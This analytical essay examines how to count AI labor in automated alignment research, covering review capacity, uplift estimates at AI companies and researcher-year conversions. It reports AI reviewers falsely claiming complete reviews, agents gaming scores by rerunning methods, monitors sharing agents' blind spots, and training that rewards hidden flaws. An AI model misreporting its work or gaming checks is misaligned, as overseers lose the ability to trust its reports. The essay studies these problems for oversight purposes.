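Alfaqeeh and colleagues also traced 256 numbers from the papers back to the agents' files. About four-fifths of the unsupported numbers were in the files, but they came from a different experiment, measure or run. A reviewer who only searched the files for each number would accept around 90% of these mistakes. To catch them, the reviewer has to find out which run produced each number, which takes longer.

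Reproducing the results of published automated research systems is often impossible. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 such systems in *Autonomous Research Agents* and found that 83% released their code, but only 38% released the random seeds or run records needed to reproduce a result.

Human research is also an imperfect standard. Kirgis and colleagues describe two trials in which NeurIPS had separate committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. A developer could therefore submit many AI-written papers and announce only the lucky acceptances.

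### Letting AI do the reviewing

Suppose an AI reviewer screens the items first and sends people 90% of the sound ones and 20% of the unsound ones. Out of 100 items, people then see 45 sound and 10 unsound. Because 82% of what they read is sound, the ten reviewers' net gain rises from 10 researcher-years to about 23. Even a perfect screener would raise it only to 30 if people still spent two hours on every item they accepted.

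The company could gain more only by accepting some work that nobody had read. The 45 sound items would save 360 hours, so the company would lose time overall if each of the 10 unsound ones lost it more than 36 hours. In alignment, one false result about a model's safety could do far more harm than that.

Current AI reviewers often don't read everything they are given to review. Smyth and colleagues gave 12 models sets of files to review, including mathematical proofs and the code of a billing service. In 68% of runs, the agents left at least one file completely unread. In 80% of those runs, they either claimed to have read everything or didn't mention the unread files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at 1.8 times the rate of agents that opened every file.

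Simple programs can be more dependable than AI models but cover less. Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that traces numbers to their source. Human checkers agreed with 78 of the 85 numbers it approved, but it approved only 23% of all the numbers, and most of the rest were also correct. If tracing numbers were a reviewer's entire job, using the program would raise the net gain in the example from 10 researcher-years to about 16. An AI model given the same evidence approved more of the correct numbers, but also about three times as many misattributed ones.

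Chen and colleagues relied on AI reviewers because their agents produced 1,601 methods, far more than people could rerun. Each agent had to describe its method in a short paper before seeing any results, so it couldn't adjust the explanation to fit them. One AI monitor checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, and another checked that the paper matched the code. A later search found cheating in 39 cases, mostly agents that reran the same method in the hope of a lucky score. This is encouraging, but the monitors used the same Claude model as the agents and may share their blind spots. Chen and colleagues note that the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

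### What experiments can check

Carlsmith divides research by how people can check it. Sometimes they only need to see whether a number, such as a benchmark score, went up. In what Carlsmith calls normal science, they have to judge whether an experiment was well designed and what its results mean, but further experiments or mathematical proofs can correct them. In conceptual research, they can only think and argue about the answer, as in much of philosophy.

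The division doesn't depend on how hard an idea was to find. Physicists could test the predictions of Einstein's theory of relativity and check its mathematics, so Carlsmith doesn't class it as conceptual research, even though it was a great conceptual advance.

Alignment includes all three kinds of work. A team can try to lower a model's score for flattery, or run experiments on how training a model to write insecure code affects its other behavior. It may also have to define what it means for an AI system to have goals, or argue that the evidence as a whole shows a model is safe. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating the first two kinds, because people have a good record of judging science they can test. Their record is much weaker on conceptual questions, where disagreements can last for centuries. If experts can't agree on which items are sound, p has no clear value in the review-capacity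 formula.

When people can't judge a piece of work directly, they can assess how reliable its source is. For example, they could train an AI system on easy problems and test whether it does well on harder ones they can still check. If it does, they have some reason to trust it on problems they can't check. Carlsmith also suggests planting subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and testing whether AI assistance helps people find them. Automated researchers could run many such experiments.

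### When reviewers make the same mistake

Bowkis and colleagues are more worried about questions on which people tend to be wrong in the same way. It is hard to define what a bus looks like, but easy to see whether a picture contains one. Deciding what a test on today's models implies about a far more capable model is harder, because a correct answer is difficult both to define and to recognize. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light traveled through an invisible "ether", until later experiments and relativity forced physicists to give up the idea. Alignment researchers can't safely wait for such a correction if it would come from a dangerous system after its release.

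Training could make the problem worse. Suppose that out of 100 items, 50 are sound, 10 have flaws that reviewers can't see, and 40 have visible flaws. Reviewers accept 60 items, and one in six of those is wrong. The company then trains its agents to win the reviewers' approval, and the next 100 items include 60 sound ones, 30 with hidden flaws and 10 with visible flaws. The acceptance rate rises from 60% to 90%, but a third of the accepted work is now wrong. If the company used the acceptance rate as p, the review-capacity formula would show a large improvement.

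Errors can also survive when people combine individually sound results. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that all suggest a new model is safe but rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave. If each paper had an independent 30% chance of missing a dangerous model, all ten would miss it about six times in a million. If the theory has a 10% chance of being wrong, and all ten papers fail when it is, the chance that all ten miss it is at least 10%. A larger AI workforce could produce a hundred such papers without reducing that risk.

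Bowkis and colleagues offer an argument rather than a measurement, and they acknowledge that many errors by current models are fairly easy to catch. One of their proposals would also save reviewers' time by having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies, chosen so that another agent could predict the rest of the conclusions from them. People could then check those few studies carefully, though they would still have to trust that the studies left out nothing important.

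### Whether checking is easier than producing

Leike argues that judging an idea is often easier than having one, and this clearly holds for some research. Ding and colleagues give the example of mathematics, where a program called a proof assistant can check every step of a proof, however hard it was to find. Carlsmith adds that if people could eventually have solved alignment by themselves, they must be able to recognize good alignment research. But people normally also have evidence that their colleagues are honestly trying to get things right, and they may have less evidence that an AI system is.

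How much easier it is to check work than to do it also depends on what the report claims. Suppose an agent runs thousands of tests and finds a conversation in which a model deceives its user. A reviewer can read the conversation and repeat the test in a few minutes. If the agent instead reports that it found no deception, the reviewer has to confirm that it ran the tests, that they would have revealed deception, and that they covered every important kind. This could take nearly as long as doing the study again. In the formula, v / t would then be close to 1, and the net gain would be close to zero even if every report were sound.

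## Speedups reported inside AI companies

Companies can also count AI labor by measuring how much faster people work with it, then estimating how many extra staff would have had the same effect. This method accounts for the time people lose to checking and correcting AI output. It also has a definite human baseline, the same staff working without AI. But people use the word "uplift" for several different speedups, and AI can make coding eight times as fast without doubling the pace of a company's research.

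### Three kinds of uplift

Uplift on a task is the time it takes without AI divided by the time it takes with AI. A researcher who writes a program in one hour instead of eight has an uplift of 8 on that task.

Labor uplift covers a researcher's whole job. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt defines it as the X at which a company would be indifferent between keeping its AI tools and having everyone work X times as fast without them at everything, including meetings and thinking. Another measure is how many times as large the staff would have to be, with the same mix of skills, to do as well without AI. For the same tools, that number is higher, because extra people help less than extra speed.

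Uplift on research progress is how much faster a company finds improvements. It is usually smaller than labor uplift because experiments also need computing power. Greenblatt's rough formula is

research progress = labor uplift^0.55 × increase in computing power^0.45

Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI now lets them produce eight times as much useful code. To estimate their labor uplift, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal opinion, uses

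labor uplift = (increase in code)^(share of time once spent coding)

This gives 8^0.5, or about 2.8. With the same computers, research progress would be about 1.8 times as fast (2.8^0.55). Greenblatt attributes about a third of AI progress to larger training runs. If that third doesn't speed up, AI progress as a whole would be only 1.5 times as fast.

The table applies the same formulas to four estimates of labor uplift discussed below. The staff column assumes a parallel exponent of 0.5.

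| Labor uplift | Equivalent increase in staff | Research progress | Overall AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55 | 2.4 times | 1.3 times | 1.2 times |
| 1.7 | 2.9 times | 1.3 times | 1.2 times |
| 2.5 | 6.3 times | 1.7 times | 1.4 times |
| 4 | 16 times | 2.1 times | 1.8 times |

A company with 1,000 researchers and a labor uplift of 4 could therefore describe the same AI tools as worth 15,000 extra staff or as making AI progress 1.8 times as fast. The exponents are also uncertain. Greenblatt finds labor exponents from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, which would put research progress in the last row between 1.5 and 2.6 times.

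### Experiments and surveys

METR has measured uplift on tasks by randomly choosing which ones open-source developers could use AI for. In its first study, in early 2025, developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. In a February update, METR (2026) estimated that developers from the first study now took 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones 4% less. These are uplifts of about 1.2 and 1.04, though both confidence intervals include a slowdown.

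METR thinks the later figures are too low. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, so some declined to take part, and between 30 and 50% withheld some tasks. The withheld tasks were probably those where AI helps most. METR also had trouble timing people who ran several agents at once, which is now a common way to work.

Surveys are cheaper and can cover a whole job, but they depend on people's guesses. When METR surveyed technical workers in May 2026, the median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI. The median estimates of how much AI multiplied the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. The absolute figures may be wrong, but respondents evidently saw a large difference between finishing tasks faster and producing more value.

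Anthropic's survey figure is higher. The company's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model's abilities and risks, reported that staff estimated their productivity uplift at 4x (geometric mean). Greenblatt complained that Anthropic hadn't published the survey question or explained how seriously staff had taken it. He doubted that the labor uplift was 4x, but said that if he came to believe it, his median forecast for an automated coder would move from four years away to about 1.3 years.

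The system card also estimated that overall progress had sped up by well under a factor of two, and that a doubling would take about ten times the observed uplift. By Greenblatt's formulas, a labor uplift of about 5.3 would double the speed of AI progress, and an uplift of 40 would make it more than five times as fast. Either the survey measured something other than labor uplift, or Anthropic was using a very different model of research. In May, METR had similar doubts about a survey in Anthropic's February risk report. It considered the results weak evidence because of the small sample, the coarse questions and their framing, and because people answer such questions inaccurately.

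Greenblatt's estimates are also judgments, but they specify the kind of uplift. In *My picture of the present in AI*, he put the research engineering speedup at 1.4x at the start of 2026 and about 1.6x a few months later at OpenAI and Anthropic. After the Mythos announcement, he guessed 1.75x for engineering and 1.55x for all research labor. Other forecasters have since cited a private estimate from him of 1.7x for research labor.

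### Why counting code is misleading

AI companies often report how much of their code AI writes. At Anthropic, according to Chan and colleagues, AI's share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. In a discussion on the Redwood Research blog, a reader quotes Greenblatt's guess that even a 90% share would less than double engineers' productivity, because AI makes it easy to write code of very little value. If people write only a fifth of the code, they have not necessarily become five times as productive.

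Suppose an engineer still writes 1,000 lines of code a week by hand, as before, and AI now adds 9,000 lines of minor tools, with each line worth a twentieth as much as one of the engineer's. AI writes 90% of the code, but the total value is only 1.45 times what it was. If the AI's lines were as valuable as the engineer's, AI's share would still be 90%, but the total value would be ten times what it was.

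Kwa describes code at METR that nobody would have written without AI, including a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on one another and a complete new statistical analysis done for a single check.

The amount of code is more informative than the share. Anthropic reported in June that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. Kwa converted this into a labor uplift of about 2.8 by assuming that researchers once spent half their time coding and that AI helps only with coding.

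The labor uplift depends little on whether extra code can make up for a shortage of other work. If extra code is a poor substitute, with a substitution parameter of −1, researchers would have moved time to other tasks, leaving only 17% for coding, and AI must have made them 23 times as fast at coding to produce so much code. The uplift is then 2.75. If extra code is a good substitute, with a parameter of 0.5, researchers would spend 83% of their time coding at 4.8 times the old speed, for an uplift of 2.91.

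The eightfold rise is also evidence against a strict bottleneck. If every project needed a fixed amount of code, researchers who once spent half their time coding could have at most doubled their code output, because the rest of their work would still take as long as before.

All of this assumes that the new code is as useful as the old and that people divide their time sensibly. Kwa doubts both. In METR's first study, ten developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. Dividing Anthropic's eightfold increase by a middle value of 1.83 reduces it to 4.4-fold. Kwa also considers a model in which AI speeds up minor code more than important code. In that model, the labor uplift is 2.3 to 2.7 before correcting for longer code and 1.8 to 2.1 afterward. Researchers may also write more code because they enjoy coding with AI.

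On the other hand, the calculation leaves out any help AI gives with reading, planning and writing. If AI made that work 1.3 times as fast, the result would rise from 2.8 to 3.2. Kwa settles on about 2.5, though others at METR disagree.

Anthropic estimates, without counting lines of code, that AI completed 26% of its research and development in August with only high-level supervision, up from 1% in March. If people used to do that 26% themselves, and supervising it took no time, they could finish all their work 1 / 0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. But if people still do everything they did before, and agents add 35 units of new work for every 100 units of theirs, the agents' share is also 26%, even if the new work is nearly worthless.

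### An automated intern and an automated researcher

OpenAI uses job titles to describe its progress. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), it announced that it had an "automated research intern". By its definition, an intern does clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In July, Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, had told The Information that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks.

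The definition specifies the kind and length of the tasks, but not how often the system must succeed or how much help it may have. In the six months before the announcement, people had to step in at least once on more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up very little of what the agents wrote. OpenAI's staff still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue.

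OpenAI's count of about three agent-workdays per human workday therefore doesn't mean that each researcher has the equivalent of three interns. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the figure shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. If each agent-workday saves a person two hours after subtracting the time spent steering and checking, 3.1 of them save 6.2 hours and multiply an eight-hour day's output by about 1.8. If each saves half an hour, they multiply it by only 1.2. OpenAI also calls everyone in its research organization a "researcher", including managers and people who build infrastructure.

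Spending also indicates how heavily staff rely on agents. By mid-August, the median user in OpenAI's research organization was using more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices, and the user at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. Over a year of 250 working days, $7,000 a day comes to $1.75 million, more than the roughly $1 million that many researchers at leading AI companies earn. OpenAI presumably thinks the agents are worth what they cost to run, but that cost may be far below the customer price.

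OpenAI reports other signs of faster work. Each person who runs experiments now runs more of them than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, and one team stopped holding help sessions because so few researchers came. The company acknowledges that its computing power also grew over this period, and it doesn't expect overall progress to keep pace with these measures.

OpenAI's next goal is an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028 that would work under human supervision to advance both deep learning and alignment. Heaven (2026) reports in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, imagines "a whole research lab in a data center" whose systems can work indefinitely and coherently. While the intern does separate tasks that people define, the researcher would have to keep a line of research going,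 with many agents working together. A single "automated researcher" could therefore be meant to do the work of a large staff, but OpenAI hasn't said how large that staff would be or how good its work would be.

### An outside estimate of the pace

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026, is the most independent estimate so far of how much AI speeds up a company's progress. A small team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

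METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic is improving its models comes from an index that combines many benchmark scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a central figure of 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analyzing the benchmarks give 1.1 to 2.9, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR tentatively attributes 80% of the acceleration to AI and is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause.

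If AI caused 80% of a rise from 1 to 1.9, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7. By Greenblatt's formulas, that would require a labor uplift of about 3.8, close to the 4 in Anthropic's survey six months earlier. Starting from 1.4 instead gives a labor uplift of only about 2. Both conversions are imprecise because a benchmark index may not rise in step with research progress, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

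METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models the company had in July was low, but says they might already have crossed its early warning threshold. Readers can't check METR's conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that could help its rivals. Anthropic had also revealed less in public than in private. In its public report in August, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and called a higher value plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the report's indicators.

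### What companies could report about safety research

These estimates are mostly about work that makes AI more capable. The closest thing to a published figure for alignment is the informal poll in which managers on Anthropic's alignment team said they would give up 10 to 25% of their staff to keep their AI tools. If 75 to 90 people with AI were worth 100 without it, the tools had the same effect as making the staff 1.1 to 1.3 times as large.

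*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures that would give a fuller picture, and recommends that companies track safety and capabilities research separately. Companies could test AI on tasks from each kind of research and survey each team about its productivity. They could also compare people alone, AI alone and people with AI on the same tasks, which costs more but relies less on guesses.

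A company-wide average could hide slow progress on safety. If 950 capabilities researchers have a labor uplift of 2 and 50 safety researchers have an uplift of 1.3, the average is still 1.97. Chan, Padarath and colleagues think safety research may be harder to accelerate, because its progress is harder to measure and AI systems may hide misbehavior.

Some of the other measures would replace guesses in the formulas used to count AI labor:

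- Time-tracking software would show how much time researchers spend on coding, and how much they spend checking AI output.
- Records of defects in AI-produced work, sorted by how closely people had reviewed it, would show how much of that work is sound.
- The number and seniority of researchers, and the spread in their performance, would show whether AI helps the best people more than the rest.

Companies would also report how they divide their computing power among research activities, and what share of research spending goes to computing. A rise in that share is ambiguous by itself, because it could come from AI replacing staff or from larger training runs. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest separating spending on people, experiments and running AI workers.

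Companies may not want rivals to see such figures, so Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest sharing the sensitive ones only with governments or outside auditors. Even this limited sharing requires a company's cooperation. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped this part of the assessment before METR reached a conclusion.

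## A worked conversion from copies to effective researcher-years

Suppose a company plans to run a million copies of an AI system on alignment research for a year. Each copy works at human speed and is as good as a median researcher at the tasks it can do. The headcount formula gives a million researcher-years. The effect on progress depends on the field the copies join, which here has 1,000 median human researchers.

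All the inputs are illustrative. Nobody has measured how well alignment research divides among a million workers, or how much of it AI can do. Two inputs, a parallel exponent of 0.5 and a taste of 3.7 for top researchers, come from the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), whose developers describe many of its values as intuitive guesses.

### From copies to pace, and from pace to people

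The copies give the field a thousand times as much labor on the tasks AI can do. With λ at 0.5, those tasks go 1,000^0.5, or about 32, times as fast. If they make up 80% of the work and people do the rest at their old speed, Amdahl's law gives

pace = 1 / (0.2 + 0.8/32) ≈ 4.44

The field makes 4.44 years' worth of progress in a year. The next step is to find how many people would go equally fast without AI. Since λ also applies to people, the answer is

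1,000 × 4.44² ≈ 19,700 median humans

Top researchers get 3.7 times as much from the same work, so fewer of them would be enough:

1,000 × (4.44 / 3.7)² ≈ 1,440 top researchers

The table repeats the calculation for other shares of the work.

| Share of the work AI can do | Pace of the field | Median humans at the same pace | Top researchers at the same pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9 times | 3,760 | 275 |
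| 80% | 4.4 times | 19,700 | 1,440 |
| 95% | 12.5 times | 156,000 | 11,400 |

Each headcount is the size of a whole field without AI. In the 80% case, the copies therefore add as much as 18,700 median humans would. The company still couldn't dismiss the original 1,000 people, because only they can do the last 20% of the work.

The 50% row is close to what some forecasters expect from an automated coder. In the AI Futures Project's model, such a system typically makes coding 32 times as fast, though Kokotajlo's own guess is 20. At either speedup, a field that spends half its time coding would work almost twice as fast. Kokotajlo's estimate of the coding speedup in August 2026 was 2, which would make the same field 1.33 times as fast, equivalent to 1,780 median humans.

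### What moves the answer most

The share of the work that AI can do matters far more than the number of copies. Ten times as many copies would raise the total from 19,700 effective researcher-years to only 23,100, and unlimited copies would raise it to 25,000. Increasing the share from 80% to 90% would raise the total to 60,600.

For AI research in general, METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) put the share at 25 to 50% in January 2026, based on educated guesses. At 25%, a million copies would add only as much as 740 median humans. In METR's model, the share rises along an S-shaped curve. Going from 50% to 73% takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute, and going from 50% to 95% takes three such increases. The forecast date for 99% automation depends heavily on how large these increases are.

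Lowering the parallel exponent λ from 0.5 to 0.3 reduces the pace from 4.4 to 3.3 but raises the equivalent number of median humans from 19,700 to about 55,000. A lower λ means more crowding, which slows the copies but would also slow a larger human field, so it takes more people to match even the lower pace. Reporting only the headcount would therefore make worse crowding look like an improvement.

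Trammell's objection that the formula fails for very large workforces has a limited effect here. If coordination tools could make use of only 100 times today's workforce, the automated tasks would go 10 times as fast instead of 32 times. The field would still go 3.6 times as fast, equivalent to 12,800 median humans, because the tasks left to humans already limit its speed.

The rule for combining tasks matters much more. Kwa's formula for coding and other work lets a surplus of one partly make up for a shortage of the other. Here it gives a pace of 32^0.8, or about 16, and a headcount of about 250,000. METR's simpler model, also by Kwa, makes the deliberately conservative assumption that no such substitution is possible.

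METR's model also differs in moving the people whom AI frees from other tasks to the remaining ones. With five times as many people on the last 20% of the work and λ at 0.5, the pace would be only 2.2 times today's and the headcount 5,000. The higher figure of 4.4 assumes that the field works in stages and that everyone already works on the human tasks whenever those come up, so those tasks don't become more crowded.

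None of these figures allows for a shortage of computing power. METR's model does, and its assumptions imply a labor exponent of only about 0.1 to 0.35. Putting five times as many people on each remaining task without adding computing power would then make research only 1.2 to 1.8 times as fast.

### Better copies and a limit on review

Suppose every copy had the taste of a top researcher but could still do only 80% of the work. The automated tasks would go 117 times as fast instead of 32 times, yet the equivalent number of median humans would rise by less than a fifth. Better copies help much more if they can take over some of the human tasks, such as choosing problems.

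Review has the opposite effect, because it adds to the human work. Suppose that checking the AI's part of a project takes people a tenth of the time the whole project used to take. The pace is then

1 / (0.2 + 0.8/32 + 0.1) ≈ 3.1

and the equivalent number of median humans falls by more than half.

| Change to the 80% case | Pace of the field | Median humans | Top researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4 times | 19,700 | 1,440 |
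| Ten times as many copies | 4.8 times | 23,100 | 1,690 |
| Top-grade copies on the same tasks | 4.8 times | 23,400 | 1,710 |
| AI can do 90% of the work | 7.8 times | 60,600 | 4,430 |
| People check the AI's work | 3.1 times | 9,450 | 690 |
| AI can do 90%, and people check it | 4.4 times | 19,200 | 1,400 |

The last row shows how review can cancel out the gains from better AI. The copies have taken over half of the work people used to do themselves, but people spend the time they save on checking.

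### Counting the same weakness twice

A forecaster should count each effect of an AI system's weakness only once. Poor taste in conceptual research, for example, could be counted as a lower grade, a lower speed, an unautomated task or extra review. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* treats the delay caused by poor taste as equivalent to having slower AI, and does the same for systems so unreliable that many others have to check their work.

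Suppose the copies have half the taste of a median researcher, so people keep the job of choosing problems. This is one reason the AI's share is 80% and not higher. The copies' taste in problems then no longer affects the research, so a forecaster who also halves the pace because of poor taste counts it twice, and the headcount falls to a quarter of 19,700. If the copies also make poor choices within their own tasks, such as the settings for an experiment, the discount applies to the speed of those tasks. Halving that speed reduces the headcount only to 15,900.

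A conversion can also count the same advantage twice. Greenblatt and Lifland gave the workers at AutomatedCorp 50 times human speed, and that figure already includes a factor of 3 for working around the clock. Multiplying by 3 again would count one year of each AI worker's labor as 150 human years instead of 50.

Multiplying all the discounts together can give the wrong answer even when each one is reasonable. Suppose a forecaster starts with a million copies, takes off 20% for tasks they can't do, halves the result for duplicated work, and halves it again because half of the output is unsound. This leaves 200,000 researchers, which looks cautious, but the correct figure is about 18,000 if automated tests catch the unsound work without taking any human time. The forecaster discounted for duplication, which λ already accounts for, and treated the tasks the copies can't do as removing a fifth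 of the workers, when those tasks limit the whole field.

The opposite mistake is to start with 19,700 and halve it twice for the same two problems. That gives about 4,900, less than a third of the correct figure. There are so many copies that losing half of their output hardly matters compared with losing half of the reviewers' time.

### What the next million copies are worth

In the 80% case without review, the first million copies add as much as 18,700 median humans would, or one human for every 53 copies. A second million would raise the pace only from 4.4 to 4.6, which is worth about 1,360 more median humans. A company that used the first million's average to decide whether to pay for the second would overestimate its value almost 14-fold.

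Hiring 100 more people for the remaining human tasks would do slightly more. With λ at 0.5, those tasks would go about 5% faster, a gain equivalent to about 1,730 median humans in a field without AI. The average rate is right for judging what the AI workforce has contributed so far, but the company needs the marginal rate to decide what to buy next.

### Comparing the supply with the need

Carlsmith's standard for automated alignment research is the level of top human experts, so a safety plan may state its need in top researchers. Suppose a plan requires 5,000 of them for a year. The AI-assisted field is equivalent to 1,440 top researchers, less than a third of the requirement. Comparing the requirement with the field's equivalent in median humans, 19,700, would wrongly suggest that the field has almost four times the labor the plan needs.

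Even 1,440 is too high if the problem depends on an idea that no median researcher could have, in which case the equivalent number is zero.

Researcher-years can be misleading even when the grade matches. In the 80% case, 19,700 median humans would take one year to make the same progress, which is 19,700 researcher-years. But the original 1,000 people could make that progress in 4.44 years without AI, which is 4,440 researcher-years. The smaller team needs fewer researcher-years because it loses less effort to crowding.

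Suppose a plan calls for 10,000 researcher-years because today's field would take ten years to solve the problem. Working 4.44 times as fast, the AI-assisted field would take two and a quarter years. Dividing 10,000 by 19,700 would instead give about six months, and relying on that figure could be disastrous for a company with a one-year lead over its rivals.

### Whether one number can describe an uneven worker

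A headcount describes what the copies do for a particular field, so it can't be carried over to a field with a different mix of tasks. In the first table, the same million copies are equivalent to 3,760 people in one row and 156,000 in another, although each copy's speed is the same in both. No headcount can describe the worker itself if it writes code far faster than any person but can't choose a problem.

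Different systems can also have the same human-equivalent headcount. Another AI workforce that made every task 4.4 times as fast would be equivalent to 19,700 median humans. With λ at 0.5, ten times as many copies would raise that workforce's headcount to 197,000, compared with 23,100 if the workforce that can do only 80% of the work had the same increase in copies.

Reporting by task avoids this problem. A company could report that AI makes coding and experiments 32 times as fast, leaves choosing problems and defining concepts to people, and adds a certain amount of checking. Readers could then apply this information to the mix of tasks in their own field and see where more people would help, which they couldn't do with only the number 19,700.

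But a list of speedups doesn't show whether there is enough labor to solve a problem by a deadline. That requires combining the tasks into a headcount, and the choice between Amdahl's law and Kwa's formula alone changes the result 13-fold. It is best to report the tasks first, then calculate the headcount from them with a stated rule. The objection is decisive only against a headcount reported without the tasks and the rule.

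### What a usable claim must state

A reader can check a claim about AI researchers if it specifies five things:

- **The human:** which group of people the AI matches, and whether it matches the median or the best of them.
- **The tasks:** which parts of the research the comparison covers, and who does the rest.
- **The baseline team:** how many people, with what computing power, the AI joins or replaces.
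- **The effect on progress:** how much faster the field advances, and over what period.
- **The checking:** whether the figure counts all output or only work that others have found sound, and how much human time the checking takes.

The table applies these requirements to two published claims and to the worked example with review.

| | Chan and colleagues | Greenblatt and Lifland | Worked example with review |
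|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Millions of researchers | 200,000 researchers at 50 times human speed | A million copies at human speed |
| Human | Top researcher | One of the world's 100 best | Median researcher in the field |
| Tasks | AI research, assuming expert-level AI | All AI research | 80% of alignment research |
| Baseline team | Thousands at leading companies | 4,000 people with the same total computing power | 1,000 people, with enough computing power |
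| Effect on progress | No figure for a workforce of this size | Algorithms improve 20 times as fast | The field goes 3.1 times as fast |
| Checking | Not specified | Not specified | People check all the AI's work |

Chan and colleagues calculate that AI progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation. That figure comes from a feedback loop in which better AI keeps enlarging the workforce, so it doesn't show what the first few million researchers would achieve. Greenblatt and Lifland's claim is more useful because it includes a baseline and an effect, so a reader who doubts the 20 can replace it with another guess.

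In the worked example, a million copies do 80% of the tasks in alignment research as well as the field's median researcher, while 1,000 median researchers do the rest and check the results. Over a year, the field makes as much progress as 9,450 median researchers would have made without AI, which is far less than a million researcher-years.
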